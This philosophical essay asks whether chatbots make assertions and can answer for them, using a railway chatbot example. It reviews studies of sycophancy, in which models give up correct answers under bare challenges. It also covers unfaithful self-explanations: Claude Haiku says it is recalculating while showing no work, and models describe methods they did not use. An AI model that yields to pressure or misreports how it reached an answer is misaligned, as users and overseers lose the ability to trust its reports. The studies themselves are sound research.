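Small children have what the psychologists Rakoczy and Tomasello call a "rudimentary grasp" of the rules of assertion. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are better at this than toddlers, because their output follows the rules well enough to suggest that they have learned them, at least implicitly. Williams and Bayne count chatbots' mixed results on Butlin and Viebahn's conditions for sanctions as another sign of partial status.

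### Adding features to the thermometer

Butlin and Viebahn's self-recalibrating thermometer raises a problem for this last move. It meets the same two conditions as the chatbot, so it too seems to be a proto-assertor, and a label that covers thermometers is not very useful. Williams and Bayne reply that assertion has many other features, which the thermometer lacks. It cannot explain or defend a reading, it cannot do anything like switch from stating to joking, and it has no abstract states resembling beliefs. Williams and Bayne say that if engineers added these features, people would become less sure that the thermometer could not even proto-assert.

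This keeps the label from being trivial, but it does not answer Butlin and Viebahn. Suppose the engineers add everything on the list. The thermometer can now explain why it showed 19 degrees and withdraw the figure when someone points out that it is next to a radiator. It has much of what discursive responsibility requires but still has nothing to lose, so pressing the feedback button is still maintenance. "Partial" can therefore describe both a toddler, who has a little of nearly every feature, and a chatbot, which may have a lot of some features and none of another. If accountability requires the missing feature, strength in the others will not make up for it.

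Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks this is true of every ability a model might have. On his view, commitment is a position among people who can challenge and sanction one another and who bear the consequences when a claim fails. He therefore thinks that no test of behaviour could show that a model occupies this position, and that a more capable model would be no closer to it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position. The case of children suggests that he separates ability and position too sharply. Adults start asking a child for reasons at roughly the age when she can give some, so her ability is part of why they give her the position. But ability alone is not enough, since a chatbot could explain itself as well as any clerk without owing the traveller an explanation.

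### From how people treat chatbots to what they are

Users may have already taken this step. Petruzella holds that people treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation. He argues that people take on commitments by doing so, because they implicitly grant that the chatbot can make claims and be held to standards. He is mainly concerned with what chatbots say about their own inner states. He thinks that people who weigh a chatbot's claims about history on their merits but dismiss its claims about itself out of hand owe some reason for the difference.

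One objection is that users only behave as if the chatbot were an informant. Petruzella replies that if the practice is genuine, the commitments follow, and if it is an elaborate pretence, people should ask why they keep it up.

Even if Petruzella is right, the commitments belong to the users, who have to judge the chatbot's outputs consistently and without prejudice. That doesn't imply anything about what the chatbot owes them. Petruzella himself says his claim is about how people treat the outputs, not about what the outputs are.

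Sometimes a thing is what it is because people treat it that way. Banknotes, for example, are money because people accept them as money. Accountability is partly like this. The clerk answers for train times because the railway and its passengers treat that as his job. But he must also be capable of answering, and being treated as accountable does not make him capable. Guinzburg treated ChatGPT as an informant about whether it had read her essays, but that did not make it one.

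### The charge that theories of assertion are too human

Theories of assertion may require too much. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) predict that existing theories will turn out to be "parochial" because philosophers have modelled them too closely on human beings. They expect that removing the parts specific to humans will produce a notion of assertion that fits machines, and that this will improve the theory for people too. They do not attempt this themselves. One of them doubts that assertion is a useful category at all, and the other is sympathetic to the view that applying a description to something is enough to commit the speaker.

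Williams and Bayne reply that the charge needs a more general theory behind it and some demonstration that this theory is better than the old ones, and that Cappelen and Dever supply neither. This is fair, although the prediction has some merit. Grice's conditions seem to exclude toddlers and a fair amount of adult chat, so they may be too demanding even for humans. But a theory that dropped liability to accommodate machines would no longer explain why the traveller can go back to the ticket window with a complaint.

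In a later book, *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) try to argue from what they call simple observation, without relying on a theory. They say that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. In their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans", and that it makes assertions. They point out that people recognise minds in one another without first settling on a theory of mind or examining anyone's neurons.

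Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever's argument leaves the hard questions unexplored, such as what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, given what engineers know about how it works. Cappelen and Dever also leave the ethical and political implications of their view to later work, so even if their argument is accepted in full, it does not settle whether ChatGPT owes anyone a correction.

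### A game of make-believe

Petruzella asked why people would keep up a pretence. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that they do so because they learn from it. He builds on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe, in which real objects are props that determine what the players are to imagine. When "the last train leaves at 23:40" appears on the traveller's screen, she is to imagine that a character has told her so. Such games can teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, but she learns where the real town is.

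Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum attributed her request to delusion. Mallory doubts this, because someone who believed she had met a new form of intelligent life would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more likely absorbed in a fiction, like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and wanted some privacy.

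Mallory's account also covers the pocket calculator, whose user imagines asking it for a sum and getting an answer. He accepts that this leaves no deep difference between simple and advanced systems. Modern video game characters have expressive faces and motives that Pac-Man lacked, he says, but they are no more real. Williams and Bayne object that language models resemble human speakers more than calculators do, and not only in appearance. Mallory can reply that internal states are not enough to give words meaning, since a parrot's brain may represent many things although its words mean nothing. But what a parrot's brain represents presumably has little to do with which phrases it repeats, whereas Marks and Tegmark changed what their models treated as true by changing an internal state. The objection therefore seems sound. A theory that treats chatbots and calculators alike also does not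 easily explain why only the chatbot is worth asking how it reached its answer.

Cappelen and Dever add that using a chatbot does not feel or work like a game. People who say that the chatbot Claude answered their question will insist, if asked, that it really did. Children whose stick breaks during a pretend sword fight can decide whether the sword has broken too, but users cannot decide what a chatbot's sentence means. Mallory concedes that people who argue with a bot in earnest are not playing. His account fits conversations with ELIZA better than it fits the case of a traveller who plans her evening around a chatbot's reply.

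He needs the fiction because he thinks chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, since no communicative intentions lie behind them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) still defend that premise in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Stone and Stojnić reject it with the example of a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. The doctor never intended to instruct the nurse, but the nurse can still say that those were the instructions. The example is not quite parallel to a chatbot, because the doctor did mean the words for somebody, but it shows that a message can have a meaning its sender never intended to convey to the person who reads it. Stone and Stojnić think it takes little for words to be meaningful, and they deliberately leave aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its words.

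If Mallory is right, any apology from the chatbot is part of the game, but the traveller really did miss the train and pay for a taxi, and would have to look elsewhere for someone to answer for that.

### Who answers for a beginner

A toddler's partial status as a speaker causes few problems because adults make up for whatever is missing. If she tells a visitor that she went to the zoo yesterday when she really went last month, her father explains what she meant and corrects her. If she breaks something, he pays for it. A company could likewise treat its chatbot as a beginner, correcting it and answering for it in the meantime. This would be one way to widen responsibility as Löhr proposes.

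The comparison with a child fails because a chatbot is corrected differently. A child may remember what a stranger tells her, but the traveller's complaint doesn't change the chatbot's weights. A father also hears the child's mistake, teaches her and makes amends. With the chatbot, different parties have these tasks. The traveller discovers the error, the developer can retrain the model, and the railway owes the refund. Unless they have arranged to pass complaints along, the chatbot can keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

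Strangers also know not to rely on what a toddler says about trains, because her speech shows how much she understands. A chatbot is just as fluent on subjects where it is unreliable, and the railway has put it on the website so that strangers will rely on it. The father mostly has to explain what the toddler meant by "zoo!", whereas the chatbot can usually explain its own sentences, and the railway mainly has to accept liability for them.

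A trainee at the ticket window is a closer parallel. The railway chose to have her serve the public, so it is fully responsible for the times she gives, even while she is still learning. Passengers can still ask her how she knows. If a chatbot had partial status, travellers could likewise question it, and the railway would owe them no less. A company that said its chatbot was now advanced enough to take some of the blame would be shifting liability to a party that cannot pay.

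Questioning the chatbot helps only if people can check the reasons it gives. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, considers a citizen who asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. He argues that when the stakes are this high, a machine is entitled to give a flat yes or no only if it has a certificate of its grounds, which auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should answer "undetermined". The citizen might accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms and still ask why the threshold for a serious case is 500,000 dollars. A chatbot can display the certificate, but some person or institution set the threshold and has to defend it. For a low-stakes question, such as a train time, a link to the timetable entry would probably be enough.

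*Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even a chatbot capable of assertion might be unable to apologise, because apologising requires beliefs about oneself, and echoing other people's first-person sentences does not produce them. On that view, a railway's chatbot could, as a proto-assertor, tell a traveller "the last train left at 23:10" but could not apologise by saying "I'm sorry I misled you". If the chatbot misleads a traveller, the railway owes the traveller an apology and would do better to send it in its own name.

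## Whether chatbots explain, defend and revise what they say

Suppose a railway's chatbot says the last train leaves at 23:40, a traveller questions this, and the chatbot replies "you're right, the last train leaves at 23:10". It has retracted a false claim, but it might have changed its answer just as readily if 23:40 had been correct. To be held to a statement, a speaker must be able to say what it meant and must respond to evidence, and a retraction alone shows little about either ability. Researchers have tested both by questioning models about claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false.

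### How far a challenge should move a speaker

Suppose a clerk is 80 per cent sure that a train leaves after 23:30. A traveller who only asks "are you sure?" tells the clerk nothing about the timetable, so the clerk should stay 80 per cent sure. Then a colleague says there is no such train. The colleague is right about these things 75 per cent of the time, and his mistakes are independent of the clerk's.

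In 100 situations like this, there would be a train in 80, and the colleague would wrongly deny it in a quarter of them, which makes 20. There would be no train in the other 20, and he would correctly say so in three quarters of them, which makes 15. The colleague therefore disagrees with the clerk 35 times, and the clerk is right in 20 of those cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

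(0.80 × 0.25) ÷ (0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75) = 0.20 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.57

The clerk's confidence should fall to about 57 per cent. He should still say there is a train, but add that he is no longer certain. If the colleague were right 90 per cent of the time, the clerk's confidence should fall to 31 per cent, and he should change his answer.

A colleague who read the same outdated timetable as the clerk is not independent, so his agreement or disagreement counts for less. A bare "are you sure?" can also hint that the traveller has seen something, or prompt the clerk to look at the board again. The clerk may rightly change his answer because of what he finds there, since that is new evidence, but he should not change it because of the question alone.

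*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two requirements for a language model. Its answers should stay the same when a user merely asserts authority, and they should change when the evidence supplied to it changes. A model that never changed its answers would meet the first requirement and fail the second.

### Advice from a model that did not exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used Bayes' rule as a benchmark in this way. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 questions, each a choice between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent, had agreed, disagreed or given no visible answer. The other model was fictional, so the experimenters could control its advice exactly. They measured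 Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, not from what it said about its confidence.

When the experimenters hid Gemma's first answer from it, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, but supporting advice only about 1.1 times as far. Advice from an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question carries no information, so it should not change Gemma's confidence. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent.

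When Gemma's first answer was visible to it, as is normal for a chatbot, it changed that answer after opposing advice 39 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the answer was hidden. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence, although it added no new information. Psychologists have found a similar bias in people, who tend to favour an option once they have chosen it. In a further test with a very easy question, the experimenters replaced the visible answer with a wrong one. The model usually abandoned it, so it was not simply copying the answer it was shown.

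When Gemma could see its previous answer, it gave too much weight both to criticism and to what it had already said, and the two errors largely cancelled out. After opposing advice, its average confidence was only about 9 percentage points above the ideal, so someone watching the conversation could have mistaken this for sound judgement.

### Bare challenges

The traveller's question is usually much vaguer than advice with a stated accuracy. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026), researchers at the company TELUS Digital, put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four models. They then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" in one version and "You are wrong!" in the other. They counted how many correct answers each model abandoned and how many wrong ones it corrected.

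| Model | Correct at first, out of 200 | "Are you sure?": abandoned / corrected | "You are wrong!": abandoned / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

In one experiment, GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its correct answers when asked whether it was sure, but far fewer when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up more when told it was wrong, abandoning 71 per cent of its correct answers, than when asked whether it was sure. A speaker who weighed challenges by their content would not do what GPT-5.2 did, because "You are wrong!" gives at least slightly more reason for doubt than a question. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to revising its answers properly. The experiment had no condition in which the models answered again without a challenge,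 so some of the changes may have been random variation.

The same Claude model behaved differently on easier questions. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested five models on 2,511 solvable mathematical word problems. They followed each answer with "Are you sure?", a question that repeated the answer, or a suggestion that the answer should be another number, usually 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept about 98 per cent of its correct answers under all three challenges, and GPT-4o kept over 99 per cent. A version of DeepSeek-R1 kept only 57 to 69 per cent.

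GPT-4o mostly kept its answers, including over 70 per cent of its incorrect ones. The DeepSeek model readily changed its answers, and it corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its incorrect answers to solvable problems. Neither pattern shows good judgement, because the models kept or changed answers whether or not the originals were right.

### Looking again and giving way

A model might also change its answer because the challenge led it to redo the work. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, designed an experiment to distinguish this from sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations. For each challenge, they ran a matching conversation in which they only asked the model to answer again, so they could subtract the changes that would have happened without the challenge.

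Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when challenged on arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds. Without a challenge, 15 per cent of its second replies contained visible numerical work. Under four of the six politely worded challenges, 70 to 91 per cent did, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. The model gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones.

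Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. It switched answers in 98 per cent of the replies in which it showed no new work. In one conversation, it had correctly worked through 54 rounds of a problem. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new value that was wrong. Counting changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from cases where Haiku gave in to the user.

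Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet's answers with full derivations, some of which contained a deliberate error. When a challenge disputed the answer without proposing another, Sonnet was less likely to abandon a wrong result if it came with a faulty derivation than if it appeared alone. Sonnet still distinguished faulty derivations from correct ones. Under two challenges, it corrected the faulty derivations in 57 and 38 per cent of replies and abandoned the correct ones in only 6 and 4 per cent.

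The experiment also included 240 short moral scenarios, for which the researchers did not assume a true answer. The models' ranking by how much they shifted when a user stated the opposite view had almost no correlation with their ranking when a user merely raised a mild objection. GPT-5-mini, for instance, shifted by 38 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in an existing test, which seemed to show that models yield more when a user objects before the model answers than afterwards. At the test's two weakest levels, only the early objections named a particular answer. When the researchers made the late objections name one too, three small open models followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often, depending on the model and test. The apparent effect of timing reversed in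 three of five comparisons. An older figure they quote, in which "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers across ten models, therefore depends on the particular wordings and tasks as well as the models.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Developers could reduce unwarranted retractions by making models less likely to change their answers, but those models might then also fail to correct a real mistake when a traveller shows them a photograph of the departure board. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for this trade-off in GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They added a contrary claim to multiple-choice questions and attributed it to either the user or a credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In half the cases, the model's own answer was wrong and the claim was right.

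Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and the credible source's answer 27 per cent of the time. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks much better if one measures only how often models give way to users, but it also rejected most claims from credible sources, including many that would have corrected a mistake. Neither model behaved like a speaker who answers to evidence, who would rarely adopt the user's answer and usually adopt the credible source's.

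The models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better record. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, the models sided with the source more often. Still, they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. *BASIL* (2025) uses the same comparison to separate the effect of a claim itself from the effect of the user making it.

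Sycophancy may reflect poor judgement more than a lack of candour. Many people explain it as a bid for approval, which Shapira and colleagues tested by telling the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same influence as before, which suggests that the models were mostly giving a weak piece of evidence too much weight.

The same researchers then chose 1,000 weights that supported yielding to users in each of two small open models and set them to zero. The models yielded less and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same side effect. Its tests of four small open models pair a user's unsupported "I think the answer is" with a reference note containing real evidence, so developers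 can check whether a model that resists the unsupported claim still responds to the evidence.

### Admitting mistakes without a challenge

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether three small models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families would admit a wrong answer before anyone questioned it. The researchers typically asked for something like a politician born in New York City, and a model might answer "Hillary Clinton". They kept only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong in a separate conversation, for example by correctly stating where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after its answer.

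The models retracted between 1.5 and 26 per cent of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of question. The answers they retracted were usually wrong, but they rarely retracted any, even though they had the knowledge to do so.

Yang and Jia also trained a simple detector to read from a model's internal activity whether it was treating a statement as true. When answering, the models mostly treated their own wrong answers as true, even though they gave the right facts when asked separately. Pushing the internal activity towards "false" made them retract over 70 per cent of all answers, including correct ones, and pushing it towards "true" almost stopped them retracting. Their retractions therefore depended on something like a belief, but that belief was often wrong. The study left out models that reason at length before answering, which often interrupt themselves with "wait,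 no". Most leading models now reason this way, so the low retraction rates may not apply to them.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) describes a commercial chatbot that admitted a limitation only after a user challenged it. In October 2024 the chatbot told the user that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time. The correction required no new facts about Tokyo, so the chatbot could have disclosed the limitation in its first reply. DeVilling argues that good calibration would not solve this problem. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the answers in which it has 70 per cent confidence, but it can still state every one of them as fact. Users need to know about the doubt before they rely on an answer, and they may have no reason to ask.

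### Saying what was meant

Someone may have to settle which line "the last train leaves at 23:40" refers to before anyone can challenge it. A chatbot can do this before answering, by asking where the traveller is going, or afterwards, by explaining its answer.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but usually answer it without asking for clarification. Claude models asked most often, but did so for at most about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions that came without context. The researchers also compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people noticed, and found that the mix differed from model to model.

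Telling models to ask when they are unsure does not fully solve the problem. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) tested three models that process both images and text. The models had to work out which object a description referred to, and were told to ask if they were unsure. Even in this simple game, they often failed to ask a suitable question when they were uncertain.

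Lachenmaier and colleagues tested a more extreme case, using 2,600 word problems that had no definite answer, often because a necessary figure was missing. The five models responded appropriately to between 18 and 45 per cent of the problems and gave an answer to the rest. Many of the inappropriate replies still mentioned the difficulty. Claude's did so most often, in about 70 per cent of cases by the researchers' approximate count. For example, a model may write that the problem doesn't state how many apples there were and then give a number of apples. A clerk who said he didn't know which line the traveller wanted, and then told her 23:40, would likewise have noticed the ambiguity without helping her.

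Models do better when a user asks them to explain their own words. Moore, An and colleagues (2026), in *NC-Bench*, gave seven models unfinished conversations and checked whether each model replied with the right kind of turn. Some ended with the user asking "what do you mean?" or asking the assistant to define a word it had used. Across all the basic conversational moves, two small Qwen models scored 91 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85 per cent.

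The benchmark deliberately tests the type of response and not its content, so any paraphrase counts, even if a better speaker would have chosen a different one. A model with only three billion weights tied for first, which suggests that the outward form of clarification is easy to learn. Settling an unclear meaning correctly is harder. If the chatbot answered "I meant the line to the coast", it would pass whether or not the figure 23:40 had come from the coastal timetable.

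### Accounts of how an answer came about

A speaker may be the only one who can answer the question "how did you know?", but a model can give a false account of how it reached a correct answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

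A chatbot's explanation can also leave out what most influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even where it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. People can also miss what influenced their choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the rightmost pair, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

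There is some evidence of real introspection too. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted patterns representing particular concepts into models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. It could not have worked this out from the text of the conversation, so it must have had some access, though unreliable, to its internal state.

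Statements of confidence are a simpler kind of self-report. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model decided whether to give its answer to a fictional user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran scored each measure of confidence by how often it was higher for a random correct answer than for a random incorrect one, so a useless measure would score 50 per cent. The four non-reasoning models' ratings in words scored between 53 and 65 per cent, while confidence calculated from the probabilities they assigned to the options scored between 62 and 80 per cent.

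The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was true. Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, changing an internal state linked to stated confidence also changed the later decision, so the stated confidence was connected to something that affected behaviour. A person who says "I'm certain" likewise signals that they are ready to defend the claim. But a traveller who asks the chatbot how sure it is wants to know whether the train will be there, and she may learn only that the chatbot would repeat its answer.

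A chatbot can be wrong about how it reached a claim and still be able to defend the claim. On Brandom's view, a speaker can justify a claim by citing anything from which it follows, and 36 plus 59 is 95 however the model arrived at the answer. If the chatbot links to the right timetable entry, the traveller can check the time without knowing how the model produced it. The process matters more when it is part of the claim. If the chatbot says "I have just checked the live timetable" when it hasn't, that statement is false even if 23:40 is correct, and it may lead the traveller not to look at the board. The railway's software can record whether the chatbot consulted the timetable, which is better evidence than the chatbot's introspection.

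### Saying that it is raining and that one doesn't believe it

All these abilities concern particular statements. Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, can be used to test whether models also grasp what asserting something requires of a speaker. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. This is because speakers who assert the first half present themselves as believing it, then deny that belief in the second. The absurdity disappears if someone merely reads the first half aloud, because she is not presenting herself as believing it.

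In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng and colleagues tested twelve models on 200 sentences of this kind. Eleven were open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models judged Moore's sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than plain contradictions, as people did in an earlier study with the same task. Rewording the sentences didn't make the models more willing to accept them, so they were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

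The researchers then kept the sentence but changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add her own comment, and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. The classroom setting changed acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. It also had little effect on "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half Robin was not reading from the worksheet. The models therefore responded to the difference between asserting and reciting, which is central to whether a speaker is answerable for the words.

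The last experiment examined where these judgements came from. The researchers described twelve situations that Robin might be in and had each model rate how likely she was to say various sentences in each one. Separately, they gave the model one of her sentences and had it rate how likely each situation was. If a model interprets Moore's sentence by imagining a speaker, it should rate a situation as likely only if it also rated the sentence as likely to be said there.

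Most models were inconsistent between choosing a speaker's words and interpreting them. In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but it looks so dangerous that she believes it is not. When choosing her words, most models had her say that the walkway was unsafe, and ruled out "it's safe, but I don't believe it is". When interpreting that sentence, they accepted that someone in exactly her position might say it. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Of the situations in which a model thought Robin would never say the sentence, it still accepted 27 to 58 per cent as possible origins with reasoning, depending on the model family, compared with 2 to 34 per cent without it. The name of Moore, the philosopher associated with this kind of paradoxical sentence, appeared in the reasoning of the Qwen models and Haiku more than 89 per cent of the time.

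Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The mismatch is good evidence that the models did not reach their verdicts by imagining a speaker. It is weaker evidence that they lack any grasp of assertion, because the researchers gave this last test only to models, and people who find the sentence absurd might also be inconsistent about when someone would say it. The questions were also all about Robin, not about the models' own statements. A model could have learned what assertion requires of her and still state things that its own internal activity marks as false. It could also have learned to avoid such statements without being able to explain why.

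### Answering well and being answerable

A later system may pass all of these tests, and so explain and revise its statements better than most clerks do. It would ask which line the traveller wanted, lower its confidence by the right amount when someone disagreed, show what its answer was based on, and correct itself before she asked.

Being able to explain, defend and revise what it says would still not make a chatbot answerable to the person it is talking to. Suppose a ticket clerk tells a traveller that her train is at 23:40, and a retired signalman is sitting nearby. He can say which train the clerk must have meant, find it in the timetable and point out that the time has changed. He answers all her questions better than the clerk could, but if he goes home halfway through, she has no complaint against him. The clerk owes her an explanation, however bad he is at giving one, because he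 made the claim.

A chatbot that explains its own words well could still be in the signalman's position. Huang and Zhang inserted answers into conversations as if the models had given them, and the models tended to stick to those answers, more so when the inserted text included reasons. A model can evidently defend a statement just by reading it in the conversation, and a different model could do so equally well. The traveller would get a useful interpretation from either model, whether or not that model had made the claim.

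Unlike the signalman, who only happened to be there, the chatbot is on the website to answer questions. But the railway can use a capable chatbot to meet its own duty to answer travellers without giving the chatbot a duty as well, even if it may seem arbitrary to deny that the chatbot has one when it can answer well.

The tests still help decide whether a railway can leave explanations to its chatbot. If the chatbot abandoned correct train times as readily as GPT-5.2 abandoned correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", the railway would need to send travellers who doubted its answers to a clerk.

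## Whether there is a lasting speaker to keep a commitment

If a clerk gives a traveller the wrong time one night, then the next morning he is still the person who gave it, even if he has forgotten her. He can take the claim back because he has been committed to it ever since, as Ball's account of retraction requires. If a chatbot gave her the time instead, it is hard to say who or what has been committed to the claim since then.

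*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a chatbot's user sees one name, one avatar and one "I", but behind them there may be model weights, retrieved memories, safety filters, search tools and several separate calls to different models. The "I" may refer to the model, the service, the character or the session. Users rarely have to choose between these. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), people can recognise the chatbot Claude from its behaviour without deciding which technical entity they are talking to. But a traveller who wants someone to take back the statement "the last train leaves at 23:40" has to choose, because only some of these entities will still exist the next morning.

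### What the traveller could go back to

The weights will probably still be there, but the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, denies that people talk to the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons. A model is an abstract function that nobody need ever run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no coherent description fits it. The lack of change matters most for commitments. Making or retracting a claim changes what a speaker is committed to, but it doesn't change the weights. The same weights may also have given another traveller 23:10 at the same moment, so anyone who held them to what they said would have to hold them to both times. The weights also go out of use when the developer replaces the model.

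The hardware is a worse candidate for a lasting speaker. A single conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California. Each chip also handles many conversations at once, so if the traveller traced the chip that produced 23:40, she would find it processing someone else's question.

Chalmers himself identifies the speaker with the conversation, or more precisely with what he calls a thread. In his definition, quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), a thread is a series of running copies of a model, where each copy after the first receives the conversation so far. If the railway saves the chat and the traveller reopens it in the morning, she reaches the same thread and can ask it to withdraw 23:40. If she opens a new chat, she reaches a different thread, which never told her anything. A retraction in the old thread also does nothing for other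 travellers whose chats contain the same mistake.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells an argument by Chalmers that virtual things like threads are real. Amazon's shopping cart runs on machines all over the world, but nobody concludes that the cart doesn't exist. The comparison makes it plausible that a thread persists. It gives less support to the idea that a thread can have obligations, because a customer whose items vanish from the cart complains to Amazon, not to the cart.

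Another candidate is the character the model presents. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that people can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. They report evidence that personas have a real basis inside models. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. In one of the models, four directions of variation accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between roles. In all three, the main direction separated roles close to the trained assistant, such as teacher and librarian, from ghosts and demons.

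A persona is a set of dispositions, so it can explain why the chatbot will be as polite tomorrow as it was today, but it doesn't include having told a particular traveller about a particular train. The same persona also appears in every other traveller's chat. If a developer trained a new model to behave like the old one, the persona might persist with no record of anything the old model had told people. A persona can also disappear mid-conversation if a user manipulates the model into playing a different one. Lampinen and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin cite, found that an internal marker of whether a claim is true depends on which persona is active. A chatbot that slipped into another persona might therefore stop treating the claim about the 23:40 as true without receiving any evidence against it.

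The last candidate is the product under its brand name. The name on the railway's website can stay the same however many times the model is replaced. Whichever chat window the traveller opens, the railway can look up what the service told her, and it can send a correction to everyone who received the same answer. This candidate does best on both counts, but only because there is a company behind the name, which could make and keep commitments long before it had a chatbot.

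### Changing the model overnight

Suppose the railway saves the traveller's chat but switches to a different model overnight. On Chalmers's view, she comes back to the same thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch would say there was never a lasting speaker. Beckmann and Butlin report his argument that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. He thinks this is too little to make a persisting speaker and calls the impression of one an illusion.

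Beckmann and Butlin think Birch overlooks how much passes between the steps. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word), and later steps draw on them. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, predicting what follows the first hundred or so tokens draws on 64,000 links to these stored results. Some of these links carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal state representing "rabbit" became active before the model began the new line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

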